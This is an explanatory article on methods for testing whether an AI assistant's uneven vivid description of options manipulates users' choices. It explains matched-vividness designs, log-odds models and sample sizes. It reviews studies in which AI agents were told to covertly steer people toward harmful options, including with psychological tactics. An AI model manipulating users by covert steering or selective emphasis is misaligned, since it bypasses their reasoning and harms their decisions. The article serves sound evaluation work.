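# Matching emotional intensity across options when testing whether vivid presentation manipulates choices

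## What vividness is and why a test for manipulation needs a control for it

When an AI assistant helps someone with a decision about work, money, health or family, it may describe one option in moving detail and another in dry summary. Matching emotional intensity is a way to test whether this difference changes what people choose. A tester rewrites the assistant's answer so that every option is equally moving, then compares the choices of people who read the rewritten answer with those of people who read the original.

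A user might have to choose between moving away for a job and staying near an ailing parent. An assistant could write that the job pays 20 per cent more and offers a route to promotion, and then that the user's mother now eats supper alone with the radio on, the phone beside her plate in case it rings. Even if all of this is true, it presents staying as a vivid scene and moving as a pay figure and a chance of promotion. The assistant could tilt the choice the other way by describing the light in the new office and the colleagues who have already asked when the user starts, while saying only that the parent has "ongoing care needs".

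### What makes a description vivid

Most research on persuasion treats vividness as a property of the message, though some psychologists use the word for a person's ability to form mental pictures. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) use a common definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. They call information vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, is concrete and provokes images, and is close to the reader in time, in space or through the senses.

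The sentence about supper has all of these. It concerns someone the user loves, mentions a plate, a radio and a phone, and describes what happens now, at a table where the user has probably sat. A writer can also change one component without changing the others. For example, "Your mother may need a carer ten years from now" keeps the emotional interest but removes the closeness in time.

Vividness is therefore a bundle, and four narrower terms help to take it apart.

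| Term | Meaning | Toward one end | Toward the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | How far words refer to things that the senses can perceive | "Your mother has limited mobility." | "Your mother grips the banister with both hands." |
| Emotional intensity | How strong a feeling a text expresses or evokes, whether pleasant or unpleasant | "She would like more visits." | "She cries when you leave." |
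| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is | "On Sunday she forgot your name." | "On Sunday she laughed at your joke." |
| Arousal | How activating or calming a feeling is | "She dozes in the chair by the window." | "She has fallen, and she isn't picking up the phone." |

A text can be high on one of concreteness, arousal and emotional intensity and low on another. "You will never forgive yourself" is intense but describes nothing that anyone could see or touch. A floor plan of the new flat is concrete but stirs little emotion in most readers. Arousal and intensity are easy to confuse because panic and excitement are both strong and activating, but grief can be overwhelming and leave a person barely able to move. A tester who balanced only the amount of concrete detail could end up pairing a hospital corridor with an office car park, two equally detailed scenes that differ in emotional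 intensity.

### Informing and manipulating

A description can move the reader without being manipulative. The mother's loneliness is a fact about option B, and a user who never felt how much it matters might decide badly. Much philosophical writing on manipulation locates the wrong in how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws on that writing for tests of AI models at Google DeepMind. In their account, rational persuasion means offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these withstand the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The result is what the philosopher Robert Noggle calls a "faulty mental state".

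Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Every attempt at manipulation causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change goes against the person's interests. An assistant that manipulated the user into staying near the parent would have caused process harm even if the user was later glad to have stayed.

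Vivid writing is hard to classify under this scheme because the same sentence can give evidence and exploit a bias. The supper scene gives the user a reason to stay, but it may also work through the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. One way around this difficulty is to look for suspect kinds of wording. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear. But a judge using such a list could well mark the supper scene as an appeal to guilt even if the scene is accurate.

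Their results also give a reason not to rely on counting manipulative cues. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which a model argued covertly for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health. In the policy conversations, the model put at least one cue into 30.3 per cent of its responses when instructed to use them, and into 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. Both versions changed more minds than a set of static information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other in their effect on participants' beliefs or willingness to act. A test for manipulation therefore has to measure what people choose as well as what the assistant wrote.

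In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says its AI assistant Claude may share evidence, give arguments, and appeal to a person's emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The document defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It lists selective emphasis separately, as one way to create a false impression without stating anything false.

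Even so, Anthropic leaves room for choosing what to emphasise. In one of its examples, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time and that the grief reflects how much the person cared, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. Claude may choose its emphasis out of kindness as long as it doesn't deceive. An uneven answer about the job and the parent is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove manipulation by itself.

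The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a rule headed "Don't have an agenda" that forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. The forms of steering it lists include psychological manipulation and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". OpenAI has since revised the document, and the summary of the August 2026 revision in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to this rule.

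Two worked examples in the OpenAI document resemble the job-or-parent case. In the first, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The recommended answer gives benefits and drawbacks of each, while the faulty answer lists only reasons to adopt. In the second, a user asks, "Should I break up with him?" The faulty answer is yes, while the recommended answer begins by saying that only the user can decide and then helps the user think back to when things started to change.

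OpenAI and Anthropic give somewhat different guidance on style. OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid subjective terms where an objective stance is appropriate, particularly on sensitive or controversial topics, which favours plainer prose. Anthropic accepts emotion that fits the facts. Both allow one-sided writing on request, such as the most moving case for staying home, so a test for manipulation should exclude these requests. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules, and Anthropic makes a similar admission in the online edition of *Claude's Constitution*.

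These sources suggest a working distinction between informing and manipulating. An assistant informs when the feelings its words evoke about each option reflect something true and relevant about that option, and the user can weigh those feelings against the reasons for choosing the alternatives. It manipulates when it shifts the choice by treating the options differently in ways that the differences between them don't explain. This distinction leaves out intention, which Akbulut and colleagues include in their definition with the word "deliberately", because a tester who has only the assistant's answers and the readers' choices can't observe it. A tilt in the same direction across many users and wordings would still be a reason to suspect something like intention.

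### How far vividness persuades

Controlling for vividness would be unnecessary if vivid writing had no effect, and psychologists long suspected that it had none. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola later conducted a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants, most of them students. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a vivid or a pallid version of a message, then measured their attitude to a product or behaviour, their intention to act, or both. The researchers made messages vivid in a dozen ways, including photographs, concrete words, and personal stories in place of statistics.

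The pooled result is a value of Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of the spread within them:

*d* = (average score after the vivid message − average score after the pallid message) ÷ standard deviation

For attitudes, *d* was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.43. For intentions, it was 0.39, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.56. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means about 62 per cent of those who read the vivid message had a more favourable attitude than the average reader of the pallid one, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

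Experiments disagreed widely, and fewer than half of the individual effects were statistically significant. Frey and Eagly found in 1993 that people accepted a concrete message less readily than an abstract one (*d* = −0.46), and argued that vivid material distracts people from a message's substance. Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive without changing their attitudes. At the other extreme, De Wit, Das and Vet reported in 2008 that a personal story raised intentions far more than statistics did (*d* = 2.22). Blondé and Girandola estimate that roughly three quarters of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance.

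The averages may also be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, *d* fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They describe the findings as unchanged, which is true of the direction but hardly of the size. They also had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures behind it, which probably raises the average. Their plots of effect size against study size were lopsided, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. They concluded that such bias was unlikely because the formal test for it fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), but with so few studies, that result is weak evidence against bias. A cautious reader would put the typical effect nearer 0.2 than 0.4.

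Blondé and Girandola then looked for moderators, features of the experiments that were associated with larger or smaller effects. Vividness had larger effects on both attitudes and intentions in studies where people remembered more of the message, and larger effects on attitudes where people had more favourable thoughts in response to it. Effects on intentions were larger in studies that used personal testimony and smaller in those that contrasted concrete with abstract wording. Whether the vivid details were relevant to the argument made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, and some draw on few experiments. The finding about memory, for example, comes from eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions.

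In the meta-analysis, vividness changed attitudes more on positive topics than on negative ones, by about 0.41 in *d*. Blondé and Girandola interpret this as vividness strengthening the effect the information already had, so that vivid good news makes people more favourable and vivid bad news makes them less so. In the example, the good news is mostly about the job and the bad news mostly about the parent. On that reading, a vivid account of the mother's fall on the stairs could make life near her look bleak and push the user towards the job. It could equally make leaving her feel unthinkable. The meta-analysis doesn't show which would happen, because its experiments measured attitudes and intentions towards the subject of a message, not choices between two things a person has reason to want.

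A larger limitation for this purpose is that every effect in it compares a vivid message with a pallid one. This gives reason to think that an assistant can gain something by making one option vivid, but it does not show what happens when every option is vivid, or when a plainly described option has to compete for attention with a vivid one beside it.

### What a flat comparison leaves open

The most obvious test of an assistant's answer has the same gap. The tester writes a flat rendering, which gives the same facts about every option in plain, abstract language, and uses it as the baseline for judging the answer. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 readers choose to stay near the parent after reading the flat rendering, and 62 out of 100 do after reading the assistant's answer with the supper scene and the pay figure, so the assistant's way of writing led 12 more people to choose staying.

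Now suppose that a second assistant describes the job as vividly as the parent, and that 62 in 100 of its readers also choose to stay. This could easily happen, because abstract language conveys a salary well enough but a family tie poorly, so the flat version may have made option B seem less appealing than it is. Comparison with the flat version gives a twelve-point difference for both assistants, although only the first favoured one side.

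A test measures only the effect of differences between the assistant's answer and the baseline. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that were themselves slanted towards one option, so the comparison with the model measured what a conversation added to slanted information and left out the effect of the slant. A flat rendering keeps the facts in the assistant's answer but removes both the vividness and its uneven distribution between the options. The tester therefore cannot tell from the twelve points alone whether the answer was vivid in general or only about one option.

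## Which versions to compare and how to read the result

To find out, the tester needs more than one comparison text. The full design has five versions of the advice, all with the same facts:

- both options flat
- only option A (moving away for the job) vivid
- only option B (staying near the parent) vivid
- both options vivid
- the assistant's original answer

The tester randomly assigns each reader to one version, asks them to imagine being the user, and records which option they choose. Nobody should read two versions, because someone who has already pictured the mother at her supper table will still have that image in mind when reading the flat text.

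Either the version with both options flat or the version with both vivid could serve as the baseline. The versions with only one vivid option measure how much vividness can shift this choice.

### Two differences and a model

Let p(a,b) be the share of readers who choose A, where a is 1 if option A is vivid and 0 if it is flat, and b does the same for option B. Two differences then matter most:

*one-sided effect* = p(1,0) − p(0,1)

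*matched shift* = p(1,1) − p(0,0)

The one-sided effect is the difference in choices between readers who saw only the job described vividly and readers who saw only the parent described vividly. If it is close to zero, vividness hardly affects this choice and the tester has little to look for. The matched shift is the change in choices when both descriptions go from flat to vivid. If it is zero, comparing any answer with either baseline leads to the same conclusion.

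Percentages are awkward for modelling these effects, because a push that takes readers from 50 to 64 per cent can't take them from 90 to 104. Statisticians therefore usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B:

ln[p(a,b) ÷ (1 − p(a,b))] = α + βA·a − βB·b + γ·a·b

α is the log-odds of choosing the job when both descriptions are flat. βA is how much a vivid description of the job adds to those log-odds, and βB is how much a vivid description of the parent subtracts from them. The interaction, γ, applies only when both descriptions are vivid. It would be negative if, for example, people who read both vivid scenes remembered the supper and forgot the office.

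On this scale the matched shift is βA − βB + γ, so the two baselines coincide when βA + γ = βB. If there is no interaction, they coincide only when vividness helps both options equally, which we have no general reason to expect. The user has known the parent's kitchen for years and has never seen the new office, so describing the office might add more than describing the kitchen.

### A worked example

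Suppose an assistant favours the job this time, and a tester gets these invented results:

| Version | Share choosing A (the job) |
|---|---|
| Both flat | 50% |
| Only A vivid | 64% |
| Only B vivid | 40% |
| Both vivid | 55% |
| Assistant's answer | 63% |

The one-sided effect is 24 points and the matched shift is 5. In the log-odds model, α is 0, βA is 0.58, βB is 0.41 and γ is 0.03. Vividness helps the job somewhat more than the parent, and the two effects are almost additive. Without any interaction, the model would predict 54 per cent for the version with both options vivid.

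The assistant's answer lies 13 points from the flat baseline but only 8 from the matched one. The gap between the two figures is the matched shift:

answer − p(0,0) = [answer − p(1,1)] + [p(1,1) − p(0,0)]

13 = 8 + 5

Five of the 13 points come from vividness itself, since they would have appeared even if the assistant had described both options equally vividly. The other 8 come from something the assistant did differently for the two options. This interpretation depends on the matched text being about as vivid as the vivid parts of the answer. If the matched text is much more vivid than the assistant's own writing, the 5 points overstate the effect that an even-handed answer in the assistant's style would have had.

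The versions with one vivid option help to explain the 8-point tilt. Of the answer's readers, 63 per cent chose the job, close to the 64 per cent who chose it when only the job was vivid, so uneven vividness could account for the whole tilt. If 75 per cent had chosen the job, the tester would have had to look for another cause as well, such as an outright recommendation or a much longer passage about the job.

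### How many readers it takes

For shares near one half, the usual formula for the number of readers per version is:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference)²

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice when half the readers choose each way. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the given size if it exists.

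| Comparison in the example | Difference | Readers per version |
|---|---|---|
| Only A vivid against only B vivid | 24 points | about 70 |
| Answer against both flat | 13 points | about 230 |
| Answer against both vivid | 8 points | about 610 |
| Both vivid against both flat | 5 points | about 1,570 |

Finding that an answer moves people therefore takes far fewer readers than finding out whether the choice of baseline matters. With 200 readers per version, the margin of error on the 5-point shift would be about 10 points either way, so a tester could easily conclude that the baselines agree when the study was too small to tell them apart. Testing all five versions with 1,570 readers each would take 7,850 people, and even then the 95 per cent confidence interval for γ would run from about −0.17 to 0.23. A tester who can't recruit that many can drop the versions with one vivid option and still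 compare the answer with both baselines, but will learn less about why it differs.

### What each pattern means

The two baselines and the answer can fall in several patterns, shown here with invented figures for the share choosing A.

| Both flat | Both vivid | Answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The presentation made no net difference. |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | The answer tilted the choice, and either baseline detects it. |
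| 50% | 55% | 63% | Part of the change comes from vividness as such and part from uneven treatment. |
| 50% | 62% | 62% | Vividness as such moved readers, and a flat-only test wrongly flags the answer. |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | The answer was plain about both options, or its tilt cancelled the effect of vividness. |

The 50, 62, 62 pattern fits an assistant that describes both options equally vividly. A non-significant difference between 62 and 62 is not enough to clear the assistant, because small studies rarely produce significant results. The tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. With a margin of 5 points, the test needs about 1,710 readers per version for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero.

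The 50, 62, 50 pattern is a problem for the matched baseline. If the assistant wrote plainly about both options, it treated them alike, yet its result is 12 points away from that of the matched text, which is also even-handed. But an assistant could also reach 50 per cent by describing the parent more vividly than the job, and a test that used only the flat version would miss that tilt. The shares are the same in both cases, so the tester also has to measure how vividly the answer describes each option.

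All these readings assume that rewriting a text changes only its vividness. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, checked a similar assumption with language models as the decision-makers. In dilemmas about ethics, medical triage, law and personal obligations, they used more vivid, action-filled words to rewrite the option a model had not chosen. As a control, they paraphrased the text without adding vividness. Across three small open models, the vivid rewriting reversed between 8.6 and 17.4 per cent of decisions on average, and the paraphrase reversed between 11.3 and 18.5 per cent. Reversals with a large change in the model's underlying probabilities were more common after vivid rewriting, so vividness may have had some effect of its own. But anyone who counted only the reversals after vivid rewriting would have attributed to vividness what was mostly sensitivity to wording.

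Rewording a sentence may affect people less than it affects small language models, but a tester could still add a second flat version in different words. If choices differ by 5 points between two flat texts with the same facts, a 5-point shift between the flat and matched vivid versions is very weak evidence that vividness affected choices.

### Swapping the vivid option

Counterbalancing is another way to stop the vivid treatment from always helping the same side. The tester gives half the readers the version with only the job vivid and the other half the version with only the parent vivid, then averages the results. In the worked example, 64 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second chose the vivid option. The average is 62 per cent, which is 12 points above an even split, or half the one-sided effect.

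Swapping cancels out a fixed preference. If every reader chose the job regardless of the text, the vivid option would win all of the first group and none of the second, and the average would be 50 per cent. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) uses this property to study AI advice. Its experiment swaps which option is the private target in each of 25 decision problems, so a model that always picks the same option scores zero instead of appearing to follow the target. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same precaution in a simulated shop, where the experimenters nudged half the AI agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, and also kept a group without any nudge.

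Averaging the two counterbalanced groups doesn't replace testing a matched text. Each reader in those groups sees one option described more vividly than the other, and this imbalance cancels only in the average, whereas every reader of a matched vivid text weighs two vivid options against each other. The average share choosing the job across the two groups is 52 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when both options are vivid. On the log-odds scale, the average of the two groups is α + (βA − βB) ÷ 2, which includes half of the difference in how much the options gain from vividness and none of the interaction.

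Counterbalancing is easier to get right than matching. If the office scene is somewhat more moving than the supper scene, swapping which option is vivid still gives a usable average of the two effects, but the text meant to be matched favours the job. Swapping estimates how strongly vividness attracts readers to either option, whereas matching estimates what they choose when both options are vivid.

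Researchers also use counterbalancing to control for order, a separate problem. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) had 120 people complete twelve tasks each, and varied the sequence of manipulative and neutral responses so that fatigue or practice would not favour one kind. This does not balance the options within a response. Their only control was neutral wording, which scored 0.22 on an index of vulnerability, compared with 0.53 for emotional urgency. The index includes the participant's emotional reaction, so a moving text can raise the score even if nobody chooses differently.

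### The controls in two studies of AI manipulation

Two larger experiments measured how AI manipulation affects people, and each had a control group that could be mistaken for a flat or matched baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each participant faced three dilemmas, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each dilemma had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

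The researchers told the neutral agent to help the user find the most suitable option. They told the manipulative agent to steer the user away from the best option and offered it 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful one. A third agent had the same goal but also a list of eleven psychological tactics.

The main outcome was a negative shift, in which a participant moved from the best option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another.

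| Agent | Negative shifts, purchases | Negative shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the detailed results; the abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases. The gap between the neutral and manipulative agents is about 30 points in both settings, far too large to be due to chance. The cause of the gap is much less clear, because the manipulative agent had a different goal and was free to stress different facts, dismiss different worries and describe the options in different tones.

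Vividness was probably part of it. The agent given a list of tactics used pleasure induction, which links the target option to pleasant feelings, in 45.8 per cent of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8 per cent of its replies about purchases. The example given to the agent invites the user to imagine how happy the option will make them, which is close to one-sided vividness of a pleasant kind. Yet this agent caused no more negative shifts than the one without a list. Vividness may still have had an effect, because the agent without a list may have written just as warmly about its target. Sabour and colleagues reported tactics only for the agent that had to name them.

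The neutral agent's presentation wasn't necessarily flat, because its instructions didn't ask for plain language or equal treatment of the options, and an agent looking for the most suitable option has a reason to recommend one. After talking with it, participants made a positive shift towards the best option in 31.7 per cent of purchase decisions, compared with 5.3 per cent for the manipulative agent. The 33-point gap in negative shifts for purchases may therefore include both the harm done by steering and the loss of good advice. A group that rated the options twice without any conversation would have helped to separate these effects. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the underlying model may have influenced people in the neutral group.

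They also had the manipulative agents always promote the same harmful option in each dilemma, so the results can't show whether the agents would have promoted the other options as effectively. With 111 to 123 decisions per agent in each setting, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or larger. That is more than three times the matched shift in the worked example.

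Akbulut and colleagues varied which side the persuasion favoured, both in the AI's conversations and on the control group's slanted cards. In the investment experiments, the cards listed terse points from analysts for one fund and against the other. In the health experiments, they carried invented first-person reviews of food supplements. One reviewer was "out cold in 15 minutes", and another felt lost in a thick fog the morning after taking a sleeping tablet.

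The difference between the cards may have mattered a great deal. One outcome was whether people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway from their starting position to full support.

| | After cards | After AI told to use manipulative cues | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 16.8% | 49.1% | 4.76 |
| Health | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.04 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of this outcome after the AI conversation by the odds after the cards, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was high for investments and close to 1 for health, even though a larger share of people moved after the health conversation than after the investment one. The health ratio was low because nearly as many people moved after the cards as after the AI conversation.

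Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the reviews more appealing than the analysts' views. They also found that participants thought the AI was less engaging and less knowledgeable about health. The comparison can't isolate the effect of vivid cards because the topic, cards and AI behaviour all changed together, but it does show how much a conclusion about an AI can depend on what the control group reads. The health cards were vivid about both supplements, but they gave three happy reviews of one and three unhappy reviews of the other, so they weren't a matched control.

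Their other measure, the count of manipulative cues, needs no control group, but it misses much of what a test of uneven vividness should detect. It records whether a reply contains a cue, not whether the reply treats the options alike, so a reply that makes both options sound equally frightening counts the same as one that makes only one option sound frightening. None of the eight cues covers a pleasant scene unless the scene makes a false promise or adds some other kind of pressure, so the count would largely miss the pleasure induction that Sabour and colleagues' agent used most often.

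The language model that did the counting was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57.3 per cent of the time on borderline examples chosen to be difficult. Across the policy conversations, people changed their minds less in the AI's favour when it appealed to fear and guilt, perhaps because the AI used these appeals more on people who resisted.

Neither study shows how much of its effect came from making one option more vivid than another, from vividness itself, or from the choice of facts. Sabour and colleagues could have come closer to separating these by adding an agent that had no hidden goal and described every option in moving detail. Akbulut and colleagues could have given some participants cards that described both options plainly, and others cards that made the same points but described both options equally vividly. Roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people per condition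 in each domain would have been nearly enough to detect a 5-point difference between these two groups.

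## Writing options that are equally vivid

The matched version is the hardest of the five to write, because it has to make two unlike options equally vivid and leave the facts about each as they were. A tester can write it in five steps:

1. List the facts for each option.
2. Fix a template that both descriptions will follow.
3. Write the vivid text for both options.
4. Derive the flat text from the vivid one, sentence by sentence.
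5. Check every text against the list for facts added or lost.

The facts come from the assistant's answer, and each one should go under only one option. For example, the fact that the mother eats supper alone could be a reason to stay or a drawback of moving, and a tester who used it for both would describe it vividly twice.

The template fixes each description's viewpoint, length, number of sensory details and people, how far into the future it extends, and its balance of good and bad. For a short text, one benefit and one drawback per option are enough. Without the rule on balance, a writer could give the job option two pleasant scenes and the parent option one pleasant scene and one bleak one, and the number of details would still match.

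The vivid text comes first because removing detail is safer than adding it. A writer who tries to make "the job pays more" vivid can easily invent a detail, such as a river view. Starting from the vivid text, the writer has to restate each sentence plainly, and if a detail leaves nothing to restate, it had no fact behind it.

### The job-or-parent texts

Suppose the list has three facts for each option. If the user moves, the pay is 20 per cent higher, a future colleague has asked several times when the user will start, and the user will live alone and know nobody there outside work. If the user stays, the user's mother will have company at supper two nights a week instead of eating alone, she has asked several times whether the user will stay, and the current job has no route to promotion.

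| | Vivid | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| A: moving for the job | A month from now, Priya looks up from the next desk. She kept asking when you would start, and she has saved you the chair by the window. The payslip in your hand is 20 per cent bigger. That evening you unlock a dark flat and eat soup from the pan. You live alone and know nobody here outside work. | A month from now you would be working with a new colleague. This person has repeatedly asked about your start date and has made arrangements for your arrival. Your pay would be 20 per cent higher than it is now. In the evenings you would prepare your own meals. You would live alone and would know nobody there outside work. |
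| B: staying near the parent | A month from now, your mother looks up from the stove. She kept asking whether you would stay, and she has laid you the place by the radiator. Two nights a week she no longer eats alone with the radio. Next morning your old nameplate is still on the scratched desk. The job you kept offers no route to promotion. | A month from now you would be having meals with your mother. She has repeatedly asked whether you would stay and has made arrangements for your visits. On two evenings a week she would no longer be eating alone. By day you would work under the same job title as before. Your present job offers you no route to promotion. |

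Pairing these four texts in every combination gives all the versions of the design except the assistant's own answer. The two vivid texts match on these features:

| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | "You", present tense | "You", present tense |
| Length | 60 words, five sentences | 60 words, five sentences |
| Time | A month from now, then that evening | A month from now, then the next morning |
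| Other person, who wants the user there | Priya, who looks up and has saved a chair | The mother, who looks up and has laid a place |
| Gain, with one image | Higher pay: the payslip | Company for the mother: the radio |
| Cost, with two images | Living alone: the dark flat, the soup | No promotion: the nameplate, the desk |
| Words that name a feeling | None | None |

The flat texts also have 60 words in five sentences each, so length can't explain a difference between flat and vivid. *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI video generators express emotion, includes some pairs of prompts of unequal length and therefore treats the comparison as only descriptive.

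Ease of reading is harder to hold constant. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) used language models to tone down 800 texts. Rewrites limited to one sentence used more abstract words and scored 24.3 per cent lower for reading ease than the originals. Rewrites with room for a second, plainly worded sentence scored 13.5 per cent lower. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, the vivid texts above score roughly 91 and the flat ones 81. The options match within each version, but the flat version is somewhat harder to read, and the matched shift would include any effect of that difference.

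A flat text must also keep the stakes. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of stories for studying how language models process emotion, pairs each emotional story with a neutral twin that has the same characters, objects, setting and sentence structure and is about the same length. In one emotional story, a man has thrown papers across the floor because his daughter's college fund is empty. The neutral twins replace such losses and threats with something routine. This isolates emotion well, but a flat version of advice about the fund must still say that it is empty.

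The template can't make the two people matter equally to the user. Most people care more about their mother than about a future colleague, and the tester should not remove that difference because it is part of the choice. Using the same number of images for each option also doesn't guarantee equal feeling, since a dark flat may be bleaker than a scratched desk, and the tester can only check this by having readers rate the options.

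### What readers infer from a detail

A reader may well conclude from Priya's chair by the window that the office is friendly, and may conclude from the radio that no neighbour ever calls on the mother. Neither conclusion is on the list of facts. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) studied this problem for wordings that are logically the same. They call two wordings information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

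Few pairs of wordings are equally vivid. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the standard example of minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". One explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Another is that people reasonably infer from the choice to mention leanness that beef is usually less lean than this.

A vivid text prompts more of these inferences than a flat one. It describes a scene with objects in it, and readers infer whatever usually accompanies those objects. They can also assume that the writer chose this detail over others because it was telling.

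Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked out what this does to an experiment. Let *Z* be the version a person reads and *B* that person's beliefs about the background, meaning everything the experimenter wants to hold constant. Information equivalence then requires, for every reader *i*:

*Bᵢ*(*Z* = 1) = *Bᵢ*(*Z* = 0)

In the job-or-parent test, *Z* is 1 for the vivid text and 0 for the flat one, and *B* might be the number of visitors the mother gets in a week. If the vivid text makes readers think she gets fewer visitors, the experiment measures the combined effect of vividness and of believing the mother is lonelier. Random assignment doesn't separate the two, because the text itself causes the difference in belief.

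Dafoe and colleagues expected readers to behave like realistic Bayesians, who know roughly which things go together in the world and update accordingly. They tested this in 2015 with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country six months from its first nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States, so that nobody would treat them as results of the form of government. In the basic version of the story, all ten beliefs differed between the two groups, each in the direction that real democracies differ from other countries.

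They also tried three remedies. Telling people to treat the situation as general did not help. Stating some of the background, such as the country's alliances, trade and military strength, reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but left the others as large as before. The best remedy was to build an accident into the story. In one version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survived and the country stayed democratic, or he died and the army took over. Since a bullet's path has little to do with a country's religion or oil, readers had less reason to revise their beliefs about either.

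For the job-or-parent texts, stating the background is the practical choice. Readers have to imagine being the user anyway, so the tester can use the scenario that everyone reads first to rule out the most likely wrong inferences, by saying that the mother's illness is stable, a neighbour looks in most days, and the new city is four hours away by train. Dafoe and colleagues warn that such details can backfire. Setting their story in the Middle East, for example, would have made readers link democracy and religion more strongly. Similarly, adding that the mother lives in a remote village could make the radio seem lonelier. Long lists of background also tire readers and become implausible.

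A writing style is harder to make accidental. The tester could tell readers that a coin toss decided whether the advice would be plain or vivid, so that they wouldn't think the assistant dwelt on the supper because it mattered most. But this would draw their attention to the style and might change its effect, and they could still draw conclusions from the radio.

Whatever the remedy, the tester can ask readers how many people they think visit the mother in a normal week, or how friendly the new office seems, and compare the answers across versions. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that most conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a described person or product at once, don't collect such answers. One likely reason is that researchers fear that asking about beliefs would affect the choice, so the tester should ask these questions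 after readers have chosen.

### Rules for rewriting an option

A tester with hundreds of answers to check will probably have a language model write the texts. The rewriting instructions that Hwang and colleagues published in May 2026 are a good starting point because they define both ends of the scale.

| | High vividness | Low vividness |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A scene happening now, with dynamic present-tense verbs and physical wording | A detached, policy-like description in static statements |
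| Forbidden wording | "Choose", "decide", "the option is" | Action verbs such as "go" and "help", sensory images, words of immediacy |
| Must keep | The original people, things and actions | The original people, things and actions |
| Must not add | Events, consequences, reasons or persuasion | Elaboration or general reflections |

Hwang and colleagues made only one option vivid. They didn't need the low-vividness texts because they couldn't tell them apart from the plain dilemmas they started with. But an assistant's answer may already describe one option vividly, so the tester needs to apply both sets of rules to each option, which gives four texts, as in the table of samples.

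The way Hwang and colleagues selected rewrites also needs changing. When a model produced several acceptable rewrites, they kept the one with the best scores. A tester who did this separately for each option could end up with a much more vivid description of the office than of the kitchen. It is better to generate several candidates for each option and keep the pair closest in vividness.

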